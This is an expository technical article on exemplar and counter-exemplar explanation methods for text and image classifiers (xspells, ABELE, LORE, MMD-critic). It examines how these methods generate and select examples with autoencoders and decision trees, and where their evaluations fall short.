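# Exemplar and counter-exemplar explanations of text and image classifiers, and how they are tested

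## What exemplars and counter-exemplars are, and what they are meant to explain

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a picture of handwriting. Developers usually build one by training it on many inputs whose labels they already know. The trained classifier is often a mass of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a particular review was labeled negative. Explanation methods try to supply the reason afterwards. Most of them mark the words or pixels that contributed to the label. A smaller family of methods presents similar inputs, some that the classifier labels the same way and some that it labels differently.

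One of these methods, xspells, works on short texts. *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) applies it to a classifier that had labelled this film review negative: "Eccentric enough to stave off doldrums, caruso's self-conscious debut is also eminently forgettable". xspells returned exemplars, which the classifier also labels negative, such as "This extremely unfunny movie in at 80min", and counter-exemplars, which it labels positive, such as "It is a movie fun for fans who cant stop". These sentences are ungrammatical because xspells generated them rather than taking them from real reviews. It also lists the most frequent words in each group, here "trash", "imperfect" and "unfunny" for the exemplars and "fun", "remarkable" and "love" for the counter-exemplars.

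*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) applies ABELE, a method for explaining image classifiers, to a handwritten nine. One exemplar looks very close to a four, but the classifier, a neural network, still outputs "nine". In one counter-exemplar the upper part of the loop has a gap, and the network outputs "four". In another the lower part is too thin, and the network outputs "seven". Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the network still classifies the digit as a nine as long as the top of the loop is closed. That is a reasonable guess from a few pictures, but the pictures may also differ in other ways, and one of those differences could have changed the label.

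### The problem

Both methods address the black box outcome explanation problem. Let b be a classifier, x an input, and y = b(x) the label that b assigns to x. The task is to return an explanation e of this one decision, chosen from a set E of explanations that people can interpret. The classifier b is a black box if its inner workings are unknown to the observer, or if they are known but no human can understand them. In both cases, the observer can query b at will by giving it any input and reading the label.

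An xspells explanation consists of a set of exemplars, a set of counter-exemplars and the frequent words of each. The classifier b gives every exemplar the same label as the input text x and every counter-exemplar a different label, and all of them should be close in meaning to x. ABELE returns exemplars and counter-exemplars that meet the same two label conditions, and adds a saliency map, which marks how much each pixel contributed to the label.

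This definition specifies the form of an explanation but not what makes one explanation better than another. It allows "The review is too long" as an explanation of why b called the Caruso review negative, because the sentence is interpretable. The two conditions on the labels are stricter, but a random handful of negative and positive reviews would also satisfy them. Closeness to x must therefore distinguish good exemplars and counter-exemplars from random ones, and closeness depends on how one measures it.

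A counter-exemplar is one form of counterfactual explanation, which is a version of the input changed as little as possible so that it receives a different label. Of the two opening examples, the nine with a gap in its loop fits that description well. The sentence about fans fits it much less well, because it shares no content words with the Caruso review, and a reader who compares the two can't point to the change that turned the label. The reader gets only an impression of the kind of text that b classifies as positive in that general area.

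A local explanation accounts for a single decision, while a global explanation describes the logic of the classifier b over all inputs. Local explanations are easier to obtain because a simple account can hold near one input even if it fails elsewhere. For example, a closed loop may be decisive for one image of a nine and irrelevant to a nine with a different stem. For the same reason, the exemplars for one review do not describe the classifier as a whole.

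ABELE and xspells are also model-agnostic, meaning that they work on any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. Many methods for images need access to the classifier's internals. Gradient methods, for example, work backwards through the layers of a neural network to calculate how its score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This is efficient, but it fails on classifiers without useful gradients, such as random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. A tiny change to the input usually changes none of the votes. The classifier behind the Caruso example is a random forest, and on that collection of reviews it was slightly more accurate than the neural network that Lampridis and colleagues trained beside it. The drawback of using only inputs and outputs is that two classifiers get the same explanation if they give the same label to every input the method tries,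 even if they work differently inside.

People want such explanations for different purposes. Lampridis and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know why a social network removed their post as hate speech. European data protection law also refers to a right to "meaningful information of the logic involved". Guidotti and colleagues consider a developer whose classifier recognises cancer in medical images very accurately but may do so by responding to the background instead of the malignant area. An explanation is useful to that developer only if it can reveal this error.

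### Word weights, saliency maps and LIME

The more common answer to the outcome explanation problem is a set of numbers, one for each word of a text or each region of an image. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) produces such numbers from queries alone, and is the main point of comparison for both xspells and ABELE. It makes many altered copies of x, records b's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME alters a text by deleting randomly chosen words. For an image, it divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, and obscures some of them. Both procedures yield inputs that nobody would write or photograph. For example, deleting a few words from the Caruso review could leave "enough off doldrums, debut is eminently". A classifier trained on whole sentences was not trained on fragments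 like this, so its output for the fragment may have little to do with its output for the review.

ABELE and xspells are meant to fix this defect by generating altered inputs that look real. This only partly works on text. Another exemplar for the Caruso review reads "It has ever under trash without to a familiar", which is hardly more natural than what LIME would have produced.

For the same review, LIME gives "off" a weight of −0.30, where a minus sign means a push towards the negative label, and gives "debut", "enough" and "also" 0.03 each. Lampridis and colleagues object that LIME misses the telling words, "eccentric", "doldrums" and "forgettable", and that it can only pick out words that already occur in x, while exemplars can bring in other wordings. The second objection is sound. But a weight has an advantage over an example because it implies a testable prediction. If the decision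 really depends on "off", deleting that word should change the classifier's output a lot and deleting "also" should hardly change it, which anyone with query access can check. A set of exemplars implies no such prediction. Readers have to compare the sentences and draw their own conclusions, which may differ.

The complaint about numbers is different for images. In the comparison by Guidotti and colleagues, LIME marked nearly the whole digit as important, and the gradient methods returned scattered points, some for the label and some against it, often next to each other. It is hard to see what a user could do with either result, whereas anyone can at least recognise a digit with a broken loop.

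### Selecting examples and generating them

Examples can also come from a collection of real data. The nearest-neighbour method queries b on every item in the collection, then shows the item closest to x that has the same label and the closest one that has a different label. Both examples are real and their labels come from b, but the collection may contain nothing close to x. The positive review nearest to the Caruso review, for example, will probably differ from it in almost every word, so comparing the two won't show which differences changed the label.

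Other selection methods aim to summarise a dataset. The k-medoids method picks k items from the dataset to minimise the total distance from each item to its nearest pick. The picks are prototypes, items that represent the data well. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data, and that people also need criticisms, items that the prototypes represent badly. Its method, MMD-critic, finds both. Jitkrittum (2017), in a reading-group presentation of the paper, describes prototypes and criticisms as the majorities and minorities of a dataset and names k-medoids among the methods that find only the majorities.

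The first three letters of MMD-critic stand for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure from statistics. It addresses a question that Gretton (2019) puts in this way: given samples from two unknown distributions P and Q, do P and Q differ? The measure needs a kernel k(u, v), a function that is large when u and v are alike. With p and p′ drawn independently from P, and q and q′ from Q, its square is

MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)],

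where E stands for the average. It adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it is zero when P and Q are the same. MMD-critic takes the whole dataset as P and the prototypes as Q, and looks for prototypes that make the discrepancy small.

A small example shows why criticisms are necessary. Take ten handwritten sevens, eight plain and two with a bar across the stem, and let k be 1 for two sevens of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within the data is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With two plain sevens as prototypes, MMD² = 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.08. With one plain and one barred seven, it is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Minimizing MMD² therefore selects two plain sevens, and a reader who saw only those would not learn that barred sevens exist unless one were also shown as a criticism.

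Neither this calculation nor k-medoids uses the classifier b. Suppose that two classifiers separate sevens from ones, the first by the horizontal stroke at the top and the second by the slant of the stem. Given the same data, k-medoids and MMD-critic would each return the same items for both classifiers, so those items describe the data, not the classifiers. Guidotti and colleagues make this objection when they write that such methods lack any link with the black box.

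Selecting only from images that b labels "nine" partly restores the link, because the selection then shows what b tends to call a nine, though it still shows nothing about this particular nine. Measuring similarity by b's internal activations would tie the selection more closely to b, but the method would no longer be model-agnostic. Some classifiers reach their label by comparing the input with prototypes, and those prototypes do explain their output. But as Guidotti and colleagues point out, such a classifier has to replace the trained black box and cannot explain it. Generated examples avoid these difficulties because the method can place them arbitrarily close to x and run b on each one, but someone has to make sure that they resemble real data.

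### Two kinds of ground truth

Checking whether an explanation is correct requires a ground truth, an independently known answer to compare it with. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term in this field. It can mean whatever causes the label in the world, such as the features of a review that make it favourable, or whatever the model's output depends on, even if the model has learned to rely on something irrelevant. An explanation of a classifier must be compared with the second kind of ground truth.

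*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives an example of how far the two can differ. Wang and Culotta trained a logistic regression on word counts, using sentences from the same collection of film reviews as the Caruso example. Such a classifier gives each word w a coefficient θ_w, adds up the coefficients of the words in a sentence to get a score s, and outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) as the probability that the review is positive. The words with large positive coefficients included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "spielberg". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name appears alongside praise in the data, though it isn't praise itself. Among the words with negative coefficients, "seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a coefficient larger in magnitude than that of "failure".

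Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label, and spurious otherwise. To tell them apart, they looked for sentences with similar contexts but different words. They matched a phrase about smooth work "under the direction of spielberg" with one that ended in "kevin", and both came from positive reviews. The name made no difference to the reviewer's verdict, but removing one "spielberg" from a sentence lowers the classifier's s by θ_spielberg.

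Suppose this classifier labels a lukewarm review of a Spielberg film positive but would label it negative without his name. One explainer returns other lukewarm sentences about Spielberg as exemplars, and the same sentences with another director's name as counter-exemplars. A second explainer returns exemplars full of words like "enjoyable" and counter-exemplars full of words like "boring". The classifier may well label all these sentences as claimed. The second set matches how people judge reviews, and most readers would find it more sensible, but it would mislead them about why this review was labeled positive. Only the first set would help a developer find the fault.

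This bears on the complaint about LIME and the word "off". "Forgettable" is certainly the better reason for a person to call the Caruso review negative, but it may not be why the forest did. The forest was right on only 67 per cent of the reviews, in a collection where half are positive and random guessing would be right on 50 per cent, so it must often respond to something other than what makes a review favourable. If it did respond to "off", LIME's explanation was correct and the exemplars about trash and unfunny films are misleading. Lampridis and colleagues judge the two explanations by how well they fit the meaning of the review, which is evidence about the first kind of ground truth.

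The features a classifier uses often overlap with those a person would use, so it is easy to miss when an explanation gives the person's reasons instead of the classifier's. *UNMASK* (2026), which finds and verifies shortcuts in text classifiers, lists ten top features for SST-2, a set of short film reviews. Nine of them are small groups of sentiment words, such as "worst", "cheap" and "lazy", that a person would also point to. If a classifier relies on these words, an explanation based on a sensible reader's reasons would be correct by luck. The same procedure would fail without warning on a classifier that relies on "spielberg".

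Word weights are easy to check in at least one case, since LIME's weights for a logistic regression can be compared with the model's coefficients. Exemplars and counter-exemplars are sentences or images, so they have no coefficients to be compared with. Their labels are correct by construction, because the method gets each one from b, but a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from the contrast between the examples. It is therefore less clear how to check whether a set of exemplars is right.

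## Turning texts and images into short vectors and back

ABELE and xspells generate their exemplars and counter-exemplars, so both need a way to produce realistic inputs that are close to x. Changing x directly rarely works. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, and almost every combination of 784 grey values looks like static. Changing a few random pixels of a nine just adds specks to it. Making the nine lean further requires changing dozens of pixels together, and which ones depends on where the strokes run. Guidotti and colleagues object that LIME and a related method, which fills parts of the image with pixels from other images, ignore such relationships between pixels.

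Random changes work no better on text, as the fragment LIME might make of the Caruso review showed. xspells represents a film review as a table with 49 rows, one for each word position, and 5,287 columns, one for each word in its vocabulary. Very few ways of filling in that table produce something a person might write.

An autoencoder narrows the search to vectors z of only k numbers. Its encoder, enc, turns an input into such a vector, and its decoder, dec, turns the vector back into a full-sized input. Developers train the two networks together so that dec(enc(x)) is as close to x as possible. Because z has so few numbers, it can record only the main ways in which the training inputs differ, such as the slant of a digit. A small step in the latent space, the space of these vectors, therefore changes dozens of pixels at once, in a way that tends to occur in real digits.

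The decoder of an ordinary autoencoder is trained only on the vectors of the training inputs, so its output for other vectors may be meaningless. ABELE and xspells decode many new vectors, so they use autoencoders that push the training vectors towards a known distribution, the prior p(z). The prior is usually a Gaussian, which gives a round cloud of vectors centred on the origin. If the training vectors fill this cloud, any new vector from it has training vectors nearby, and the decoder should turn it into a sensible text or image.

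### ABELE's adversarial autoencoder

ABELE uses a design that Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, introduced. It adds a third network, the discriminator D, which takes a vector z and estimates the probability that z is a random draw from the prior and not an encoded input. Training goes through the images in small batches and runs two phases on each batch:

1. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder change so as to reduce the difference between each image and its reconstruction.
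2. In the regularization phase, the discriminator changes so as to separate encoded images from draws from the prior, and then the encoder changes so as to make them harder to separate.

*Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018), a comparison of models that generate sentences, writes out the objectives. Let q(z) be the distribution of the encoded training data, and let E_p and E_q stand for averages over draws from p and q. In the regularization phase the discriminator maximises

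E_p[log D(z)] + E_q[log(1 − D(z))],

and the encoder maximises E_q[log D(z)]. If training succeeds, q matches p. Makhzani and colleagues tried this on MNIST with vectors of only two numbers, and the encoded digits filled the Gaussian without visible holes. When they gave each digit its own Gaussian, upright handwriting ended up in the same part of each one and tilted handwriting in another part.

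Guidotti and colleagues trained one such autoencoder for each of three image collections. They report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared pixel difference between an image and its reconstruction.

| Collection | Numbers per image | Latent numbers (k) | RMSE, training images | RMSE, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 4 | 39.80 | 43.64 |
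| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 8 | 27.41 | 30.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 3,072 | 16 | 20.26 | 45.12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they do in the paper's masking experiments, turning 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white would give an error of 43.64. In practice the error probably spreads over blurred edges. Still, the gap in the loop that turned a nine into a four may be only a few pixels wide, so a reconstruction can easily differ from x by more than the change the explanation describes.

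On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the error more than doubles from training to test images, while on the other two collections it rises by about a tenth. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder seems to have fitted its 8,000 training photographs too closely to describe new ones well. The test error matters more because Guidotti and colleagues evaluated explanations on the 2,000 held-out images. They print sample explanations for digits and clothing but omit CIFAR-10 for lack of space, so readers can't judge by eye how much the error matters there.

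### What the threshold of 0.5 tests

After training, ABELE keeps the discriminator as a filter and decodes a new latent vector only if it passes the discriminator's validity threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Guidotti and colleagues note that a higher threshold would admit only more reliable exemplars, while a lower one would speed up generation.

They describe the threshold as separating real from fake exemplars, which sounds like a check on whether the decoded picture looks real. But D never receives a picture. It only compares vectors with the prior, and its objective implies something odd about the filter. At any one z, the discriminator's objective is p(z)·log D + q(z)·log(1 − D), and the value of D that maximises this is

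D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

This is at least 0.5 exactly when p(z) ≥ q(z). If the prior has a density of 0.3 in some region and the encoded images have a density of 0.1, D is 0.75 and a vector there passes, even though few training images lie nearby. If the densities are swapped, D is 0.25 and the vector fails, despite the many training images around it. If q matches p everywhere, which is the aim of the training, D is 0.5 for every vector and the filter can't separate them.

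Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, and the filter may still reject vectors far outside the cloud. But passing the filter is poor evidence that an exemplar looks like a real image. The decoded images and the reconstruction error are better evidence.

### The three autoencoders of xspells

xspells uses a variational autoencoder, which pushes vectors towards the prior without a discriminator. For each text x, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for every latent number and draws z from the resulting Gaussian, q(z|x). Training minimises

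reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the text's Gaussian is from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, it equals ½·Σ(μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²). The two terms conflict because reconstruction works best when each text has its own narrow Gaussian, but the divergence is zero only when every text has the same one, with μ_i = 0 and σ_i = 1. In that case z carries no information about the text.

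Makhzani and colleagues compared the two designs on digits and found that the variational one left patches of the latent space empty. They judged this by eye on vectors of two numbers, so it is weak evidence about texts and much longer vectors. Text brings a different difficulty because of how the decoder works. The encoder and decoder of xspells are LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The decoder predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it, and can often do so fairly well without z. Training can then push the divergence almost to zero with little increase in reconstruction error.

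This happened in the extended version of xspells from 2022, for which the developers tried three autoencoders. The first, SVAE (S for standard), was trained on texts separate from those to be explained: 1,049 tweets for a hate-speech classifier and 1,998 film reviews for a sentiment classifier. That is little data for a network with 500 latent numbers. Its error on unseen texts began to rise after about 30 passes through the data, and the divergence term became very small. A common remedy, giving that term little weight at first and gradually increasing it, did not help enough, and the developers abandoned SVAE.

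The reconstruction error is the cosine distance between the TF-IDF vectors of x and its reconstruction. These vectors hold one weight per word and give rare words more weight than common ones. The error is 0 when the two texts contain the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. SVAE's average error was 0.95 on both tweets and reviews. If all words had equal weight, a twenty-word review and a twenty-word reconstruction that shared one word would have an error of 0.95.

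BVAE (B for best case) has the same design but was trained on the texts that xspells would later explain. The developers defend this as realistic for someone debugging a classifier on a fixed set of texts. It is less realistic for a user whose post a social network has just removed, unless someone retrains the autoencoder with that post included. OVAE uses Optimus, an autoencoder with 768 latent numbers that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. The developers halved the weight of the divergence term and tuned Optimus for ten passes on each collection, using texts separate from those to be explained.

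| Collection | Average words per text | Error of BVAE | Error of OVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 20.36 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 21.64 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| YouTube comments | 21.01 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Political statements | 18.38 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Questions | 8.76 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

By this measure, Optimus did no better on tweets and reviews than the autoencoder it replaced. The developers reply that a high error does not make its texts useless, because they are similar in meaning but more varied in wording. This is partly fair, since the measure counts every synonym as a mistake. But the random forest they explain takes TF-IDF vectors as input, so an error of 0.95 means that x and its reconstruction have almost nothing in common as inputs to the forest, even if a human reader would find them close in meaning.

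These figures also cast doubt on the errors that Lampridis and colleagues reported in 2020, which were 0.26 on tweets and 0.59 on film reviews. Their autoencoder had supposedly learned from texts separate from those to be explained. SVAE was trained that way too, but its error was 0.95. The 2020 figures instead match BVAE almost exactly. Most likely, Lampridis and colleagues measured the error on texts that the autoencoder had already seen. If so, the exemplars for the Caruso review may also come from an autoencoder that had trained on that review, and a new review would get worse ones.

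Readers can rerun part of this with *X-SPELLS-V2*, Lampridis, State and colleagues' code repository for the extended version. It includes programs for SVAE and BVAE, but users have to download Optimus and adapt its scripts by hand.

### Skin lesions and mode collapse

*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) applies ABELE to more complex inputs than digits or short comments. The classifier is a network that sorts close-up photographs of skin into eight diagnoses, including melanoma and harmless moles. Each colour photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

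An adversarial autoencoder with ordinary training performed extremely poorly on these photographs, mainly because of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few different outputs. Training moves the generator towards whichever output the current discriminator scores as most plausible, and does not move it away unless the discriminator learns to reject that output. In an adversarial autoencoder the encoder acts as the generator, so collapse would mean that it gives many different lesions nearly the same vector, and the decoder then returns nearly the same picture for all of them. Such an autoencoder is useless for explanation because a patient's photograph and its supposed neighbours would all look alike.

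As the encoder improves, the discriminator comes closer to guessing, and further training on its feedback can undo the progress. Metta and colleagues add that medical data make training harder because the datasets are small and unbalanced, and large images take so much memory that each batch can hold only a few.

Their main remedy was to grow the autoencoder in stages. They first trained a shallow one on photographs shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They then copied its weights into a deeper network for 14 × 14 pixels, trained that, and kept doubling the image size until the sixth network handled the full 224 × 224. The early networks learn the broad shape and colour of a lesion, and the later ones add detail. The latent space had 256 dimensions throughout, because a much smaller one gave blurred and monotonous images.

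Metta and colleagues combined this growing with several other techniques. They added random noise to the training images and asked the autoencoder to reconstruct the clean versions, which prevents it from just copying its input. They also gave the discriminator a measure of how similar the items in a batch were, so that it could reject a batch of near-duplicates. Because they present the techniques together, the result doesn't show how much the growing alone contributed.

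With all the techniques combined, mode collapse was much rarer, and the RMSE ranged from 0.08 for the most common diagnosis to 0.24 for the rarest. These values are presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the MNIST test error would be 0.17. Metta and colleagues remark that malignant cancers usually make up a small share of collections like this one, so the reconstructions may be worst for the diagnoses where a doctor most needs a reliable explanation.

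They also trained the classifier and the autoencoder separately, to show that ABELE can work when the classifier's training data are not available. But both networks learned from the same public collection, so this remains untested. In any case, ABELE needs many images of the same kind as x, in addition to query access to b.

### What the decoder cannot express

ABELE and xspells probe the classifier b only on decoded examples, so their explanations can reflect only how b classifies inputs that the decoder can produce. For MNIST, these inputs form a set of at most four dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

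The LSTM decoder of xspells chooses every word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 5,287 entries for film reviews. If "spielberg" is not among them, no exemplar or counter-exemplar can contain the name, even if the classifier's decision depends entirely on it. The training objective also limits what a decoder reproduces. If a digit classifier outputs "nine" whenever one pixel in the corner is white, and the decoder drops that pixel, the RMSE on a typical test digit rises only from 43.6 to 44.6, so training does little to preserve it. LIME could find this fault, because it would at some point obscure the corner and the label would change. Methods that use an autoencoder to keep their inputs realistic can miss whatever it discards as noise, and a classifier may well depend on that. The diffusion models in later image methods reproduce more detail, but any generator still loses some.

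The same example shows a more immediate problem. The reconstruction dec(enc(x)) lacks the white pixel, so b may label it differently from x. Both methods build their neighbourhood around the vector of x, so if the labels differ, the neighbourhood is centred on an input that b treats differently from the one being explained. A single query to b is enough to check whether the labels differ.

ABELE sorts its neighbours into exemplars, which b gives the same label as the original image x, and counter-exemplars, which b labels differently. Guidotti and colleagues don't describe checking whether b gives x and its reconstruction the same label. If it doesn't, the reconstruction itself qualifies as a counter-exemplar, but the label changed because of an autoencoder error.

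xspells has an indirect safeguard. It trains a decision tree to imitate b on the decoded texts, and starts again with a new neighbourhood if the tree gives the vector of x a label other than b(x). Lampridis and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments. If b labels the reconstruction differently, however, a new neighbourhood around the same vector will probably lead to the same mismatch, so starting again is not much of a remedy. The 2022 version words the condition differently. It takes for granted that b gives x and its reconstruction the same label, so there the report that nothing went wrong covers only mistakes by the tree.

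An example published in 2022 suggests that the assumption may have failed. The text is a spam comment, "Check out this video on youtube". In the run with BVAE, the random forest labels it correctly, and the exemplars are requests to subscribe. In the run with Optimus, the forest reportedly misclassified it, and one exemplar is "best song for dancing". A forest's label for a sentence cannot depend on which autoencoder the explainer uses, so either the developers trained a new forest for the second run, or they explained the label of the reconstruction. If they explained the reconstruction's label, xspells explained the forest's decision about a different comment.

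## Probing the classifier and choosing the examples to show

With a trained autoencoder, ABELE and xspells can turn any latent vector into a picture or a sentence and run the black box b on it. They still have to choose which vectors to try and which results to show. For an input x with the label y = b(x), both methods do this in the same eight steps:

1. Encode x as a latent vector z.
2. Generate many other latent vectors around z, which form the neighbourhood.
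3. Decode each of them into an image or a text.
4. Query b on every decoded image or text and record the label.
5. Fit a decision tree that predicts these labels from the latent vectors.
6. Follow z down the tree to its leaf. The conditions along the way are the rule for x.
7. Choose exemplars from vectors that satisfy the rule, and counter-exemplars from vectors that violate it.
8. Decode the chosen vectors and show the results.

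The decision tree compares one latent number with a threshold at each step until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label. The tree is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates b within the neighbourhood. Because its inputs are latent vectors rather than pixels or words, it approximates the decoder and b together.

### LORE, the parent method

The idea of explaining a decision through a local tree comes from LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed for tables with named columns. Their example is a loan applicant who is 22, has no job and no car, and asks for 10,000. The black box denies the loan. LORE returns one rule for this decision and two counterfactual rules:

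- age ≤ 25, no job, amount > 5,000 → deny
- age > 25, amount ≤ 5,000 → grant
- job = clerk, owns a car → grant

The first rule is the path from the top of the tree to the applicant's leaf. The other two are paths to leaves with the opposite label. A tree can have many such leaves, so LORE keeps the ones with the fewest conditions that the applicant violates. Here he violates two conditions of each counterfactual rule. If a leaf granted loans to everyone over 25, he would violate only one condition, and LORE would return that leaf instead. Every violation counts equally, however hard it is to change, so waiting four years counts the same as finding a job as a clerk.

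LORE guarantees only that these changes alter the tree's prediction. If the tree approximates b poorly at that point, the applicant could follow the advice and still be denied the loan. Querying b with the changed application would show whether b approves it.

The method assumes that the boundary between b's labels may be complicated overall but is simple close to x. The tree needs examples from both sides of that boundary to find it. Guidotti and colleagues criticise LIME for generating neighbours at random, without considering how b's labels are distributed around x. LORE instead uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines pairs of them (crossover), changes some of their values at random (mutation), and favours those with the highest fitness scores when forming the next generation.

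LORE runs the algorithm twice, for ten generations each time, with a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.2. One run favours records close to x with the same label, and the other favours close records with the other label. Each run supplies half of the neighbourhood. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the distance as a weighted sum of mismatches in categories such as job and differences in numbers such as age.

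### Two ways to fill the neighbourhood

ABELE moves this procedure into the latent space. Guidotti and colleagues also allow random generation, but used the genetic algorithm in their experiments. The main module in the code repository, *Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars*, is named "ilore", for image local rule-based explainer, and requires deap, a library for genetic algorithms. The search needs b's label for candidates in every generation, so it queries b more times than the number of neighbours it produces, but it looks specifically for images on the other side of the boundary.

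xspells goes back to random generation. Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, generated 600 latent vectors per text, removed duplicates, and kept the 200 nearest to z by ordinary Euclidean distance. Their justification is that the encoder spreads the data uniformly over the latent space. Cutting 600 to 200 is supposed to balance variety with closeness to x.

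With 500 latent numbers, however, keeping only the nearest 200 of the 600 texts may achieve very little. Lampridis and colleagues say the vectors are generated randomly but don't name a distribution. Suppose the 600 vectors come from the standard Gaussian prior and z is a typical vector from it too. Their average distance from z is then about 31.6, and even the closest is about 29 away. The origin, at the centre of the distribution, is only 22 away, so it is closer to z than any of them. The nearest 200 texts in xspells would therefore be hardly nearer than the other 400, and "neighbourhood" may overstate how close they are. In the four dimensions that ABELE uses for digits, the closest of 600 draws would be about 0.6 away, and the average would be 2.7.

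The published examples fit this calculation. One of the explained texts is a question about why the president would close the embassy to the Vatican. The sentences xspells returned for it included a claim about medical marijuana and "with those first principles it allowed a fellow like me to get in". Neither is close in meaning to the question. The explanations do depend on the classifier, since the second sentence is a counter-exemplar for a random forest and an exemplar for a neural network.

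Random generation also gives no control over the mix of labels. If the rarer label makes up less than 40 per cent of the neighbourhood, xspells applies SMOTE, a standard procedure for unbalanced data. SMOTE picks two nearby vectors with the rarer label and adds a new one at a random point on the line between them. It assumes that the new vector also has the rarer label, which may be false if the boundary is curved and can be checked only by querying b. Lampridis and colleagues switched SMOTE off for Optimus, the pretrained autoencoder.

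### From the tree to the examples

xspells picks its examples from the neighbours it has already tested. A candidate exemplar lies in the same leaf as z, and b gives its decoded text the label y. A candidate counter-exemplar lies outside that leaf, and b gives its text a different label. In the simplest version, xspells shows the five candidates of each kind that are closest to z. A neighbour that b labels differently from x but that the tree puts in x's leaf falls into neither group, even if it is the closest counter-exemplar of all.

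xspells also shows the five most frequent words in each group. Five short sentences are a small basis for a word count. In the example about the embassy, the five words for the forest's counter-exemplars are "first", "principles", "allowed", "fellow" and "like", and all of them occur in the single sentence about first principles. Three of them are also on the list for the exemplars, so the two lists hardly contrast.

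Like LORE, ABELE derives counterfactual rules from the tree by choosing the paths to other labels with the fewest conditions that z violates. It then draws new random latent vectors and keeps those that satisfy the rule for x or one of the counterfactual rules. Vectors that also pass the discriminator become exemplars if they satisfy the rule for x and counter-exemplars if they satisfy a counterfactual rule.

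The description of this last step doesn't mention querying b again. Guidotti and colleagues report b's labels for the counter-exemplars they discuss, such as the nine that became a four, so they queried b at least for those. An implementation that skipped this query would label its pictures using only the tree, which can be wrong, especially in parts of a leaf where the neighbourhood had no vectors.

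### Choosing counter-exemplars that differ from each other

The five closest counter-exemplars may all be variations on one sentence. The 2022 version of xspells therefore usually selects a varied set, by solving a small optimisation problem. Let A be the set of candidate counter-exemplars. For a subset S of A, let N(S) contain every candidate that is among the m nearest neighbours of at least one member of S, where each candidate counts as its own first neighbour. The objective is

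g(S) = |N(S)| − λ · Σ dist(a, z), summed over all a in S,

and xspells looks for the set of at most five candidates with the highest g. The first term, called coverage, counts the candidates that S represents. The second penalises distance from x. The distances here are Euclidean, after scaling every coordinate to run from 0 to 1. Lampridis and colleagues set m to 5. (They write k for this number, the same letter as for the number of latent dimensions.)

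If the weight λ is too large, the best choice is to show nothing. Let a₀ be the candidate closest to z, at distance d₀. Showing a₀ alone gives g = m − λd₀, which is positive when λ < m/d₀. Since m is at least 1, any λ below 1/d₀ meets this condition, and Lampridis and colleagues choose λ = 1/(2d₀).

Trying every set soon takes a lot of computation, since 80 candidates give about 24 million sets of five. xspells uses a shortcut from *An Efficient Framework for Balancing Submodularity and Cost* (Nikolakaki, Ene and Terzi, 2020), which studies problems such as hiring a team that covers many skills for little money. Coverage has diminishing returns, in that a new expert adds fewer new skills to a large team than to a small one. This property is called submodularity. For coverage alone, the greedy algorithm, which always adds the item with the largest gain, is guaranteed to reach at least 1 −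 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

Subtracting a cost destroys this guarantee, because the total can become negative. A fast algorithm that promised any fixed fraction of the best total would also reveal whether that total is positive. That question is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Nikolakaki and colleagues therefore prove something weaker. Their algorithm counts every cost twice, adds the candidate with the largest gain, and stops when it has enough items or no candidate has a positive gain. If S is its result, S* the best possible set, and cost(S) the second term of g, then

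|N(S)| − cost(S) ≥ ½ · |N(S*)| − cost(S*).

Other algorithms raise the factor from ½ to 0.63, the best any fast algorithm can reach, but they take longer. The extra time matters for large social networks but hardly for a neighbourhood of 200 texts.

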